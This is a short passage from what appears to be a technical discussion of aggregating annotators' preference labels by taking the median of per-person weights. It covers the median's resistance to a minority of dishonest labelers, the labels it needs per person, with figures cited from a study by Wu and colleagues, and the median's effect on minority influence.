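The median also resists outright attackers, since they can't push a weight outside the range of honest annotators' weights if they make up less than half of the group. However, it needs enough labels from each person to estimate their weights. The 70 people who labeled the full safety dataset in Wu and colleagues' study averaged about 4,700 pairs each, barely more than one pair per feature for a model with 4,096 features. The median also gives a minority little influence over any weight on which most people agree.
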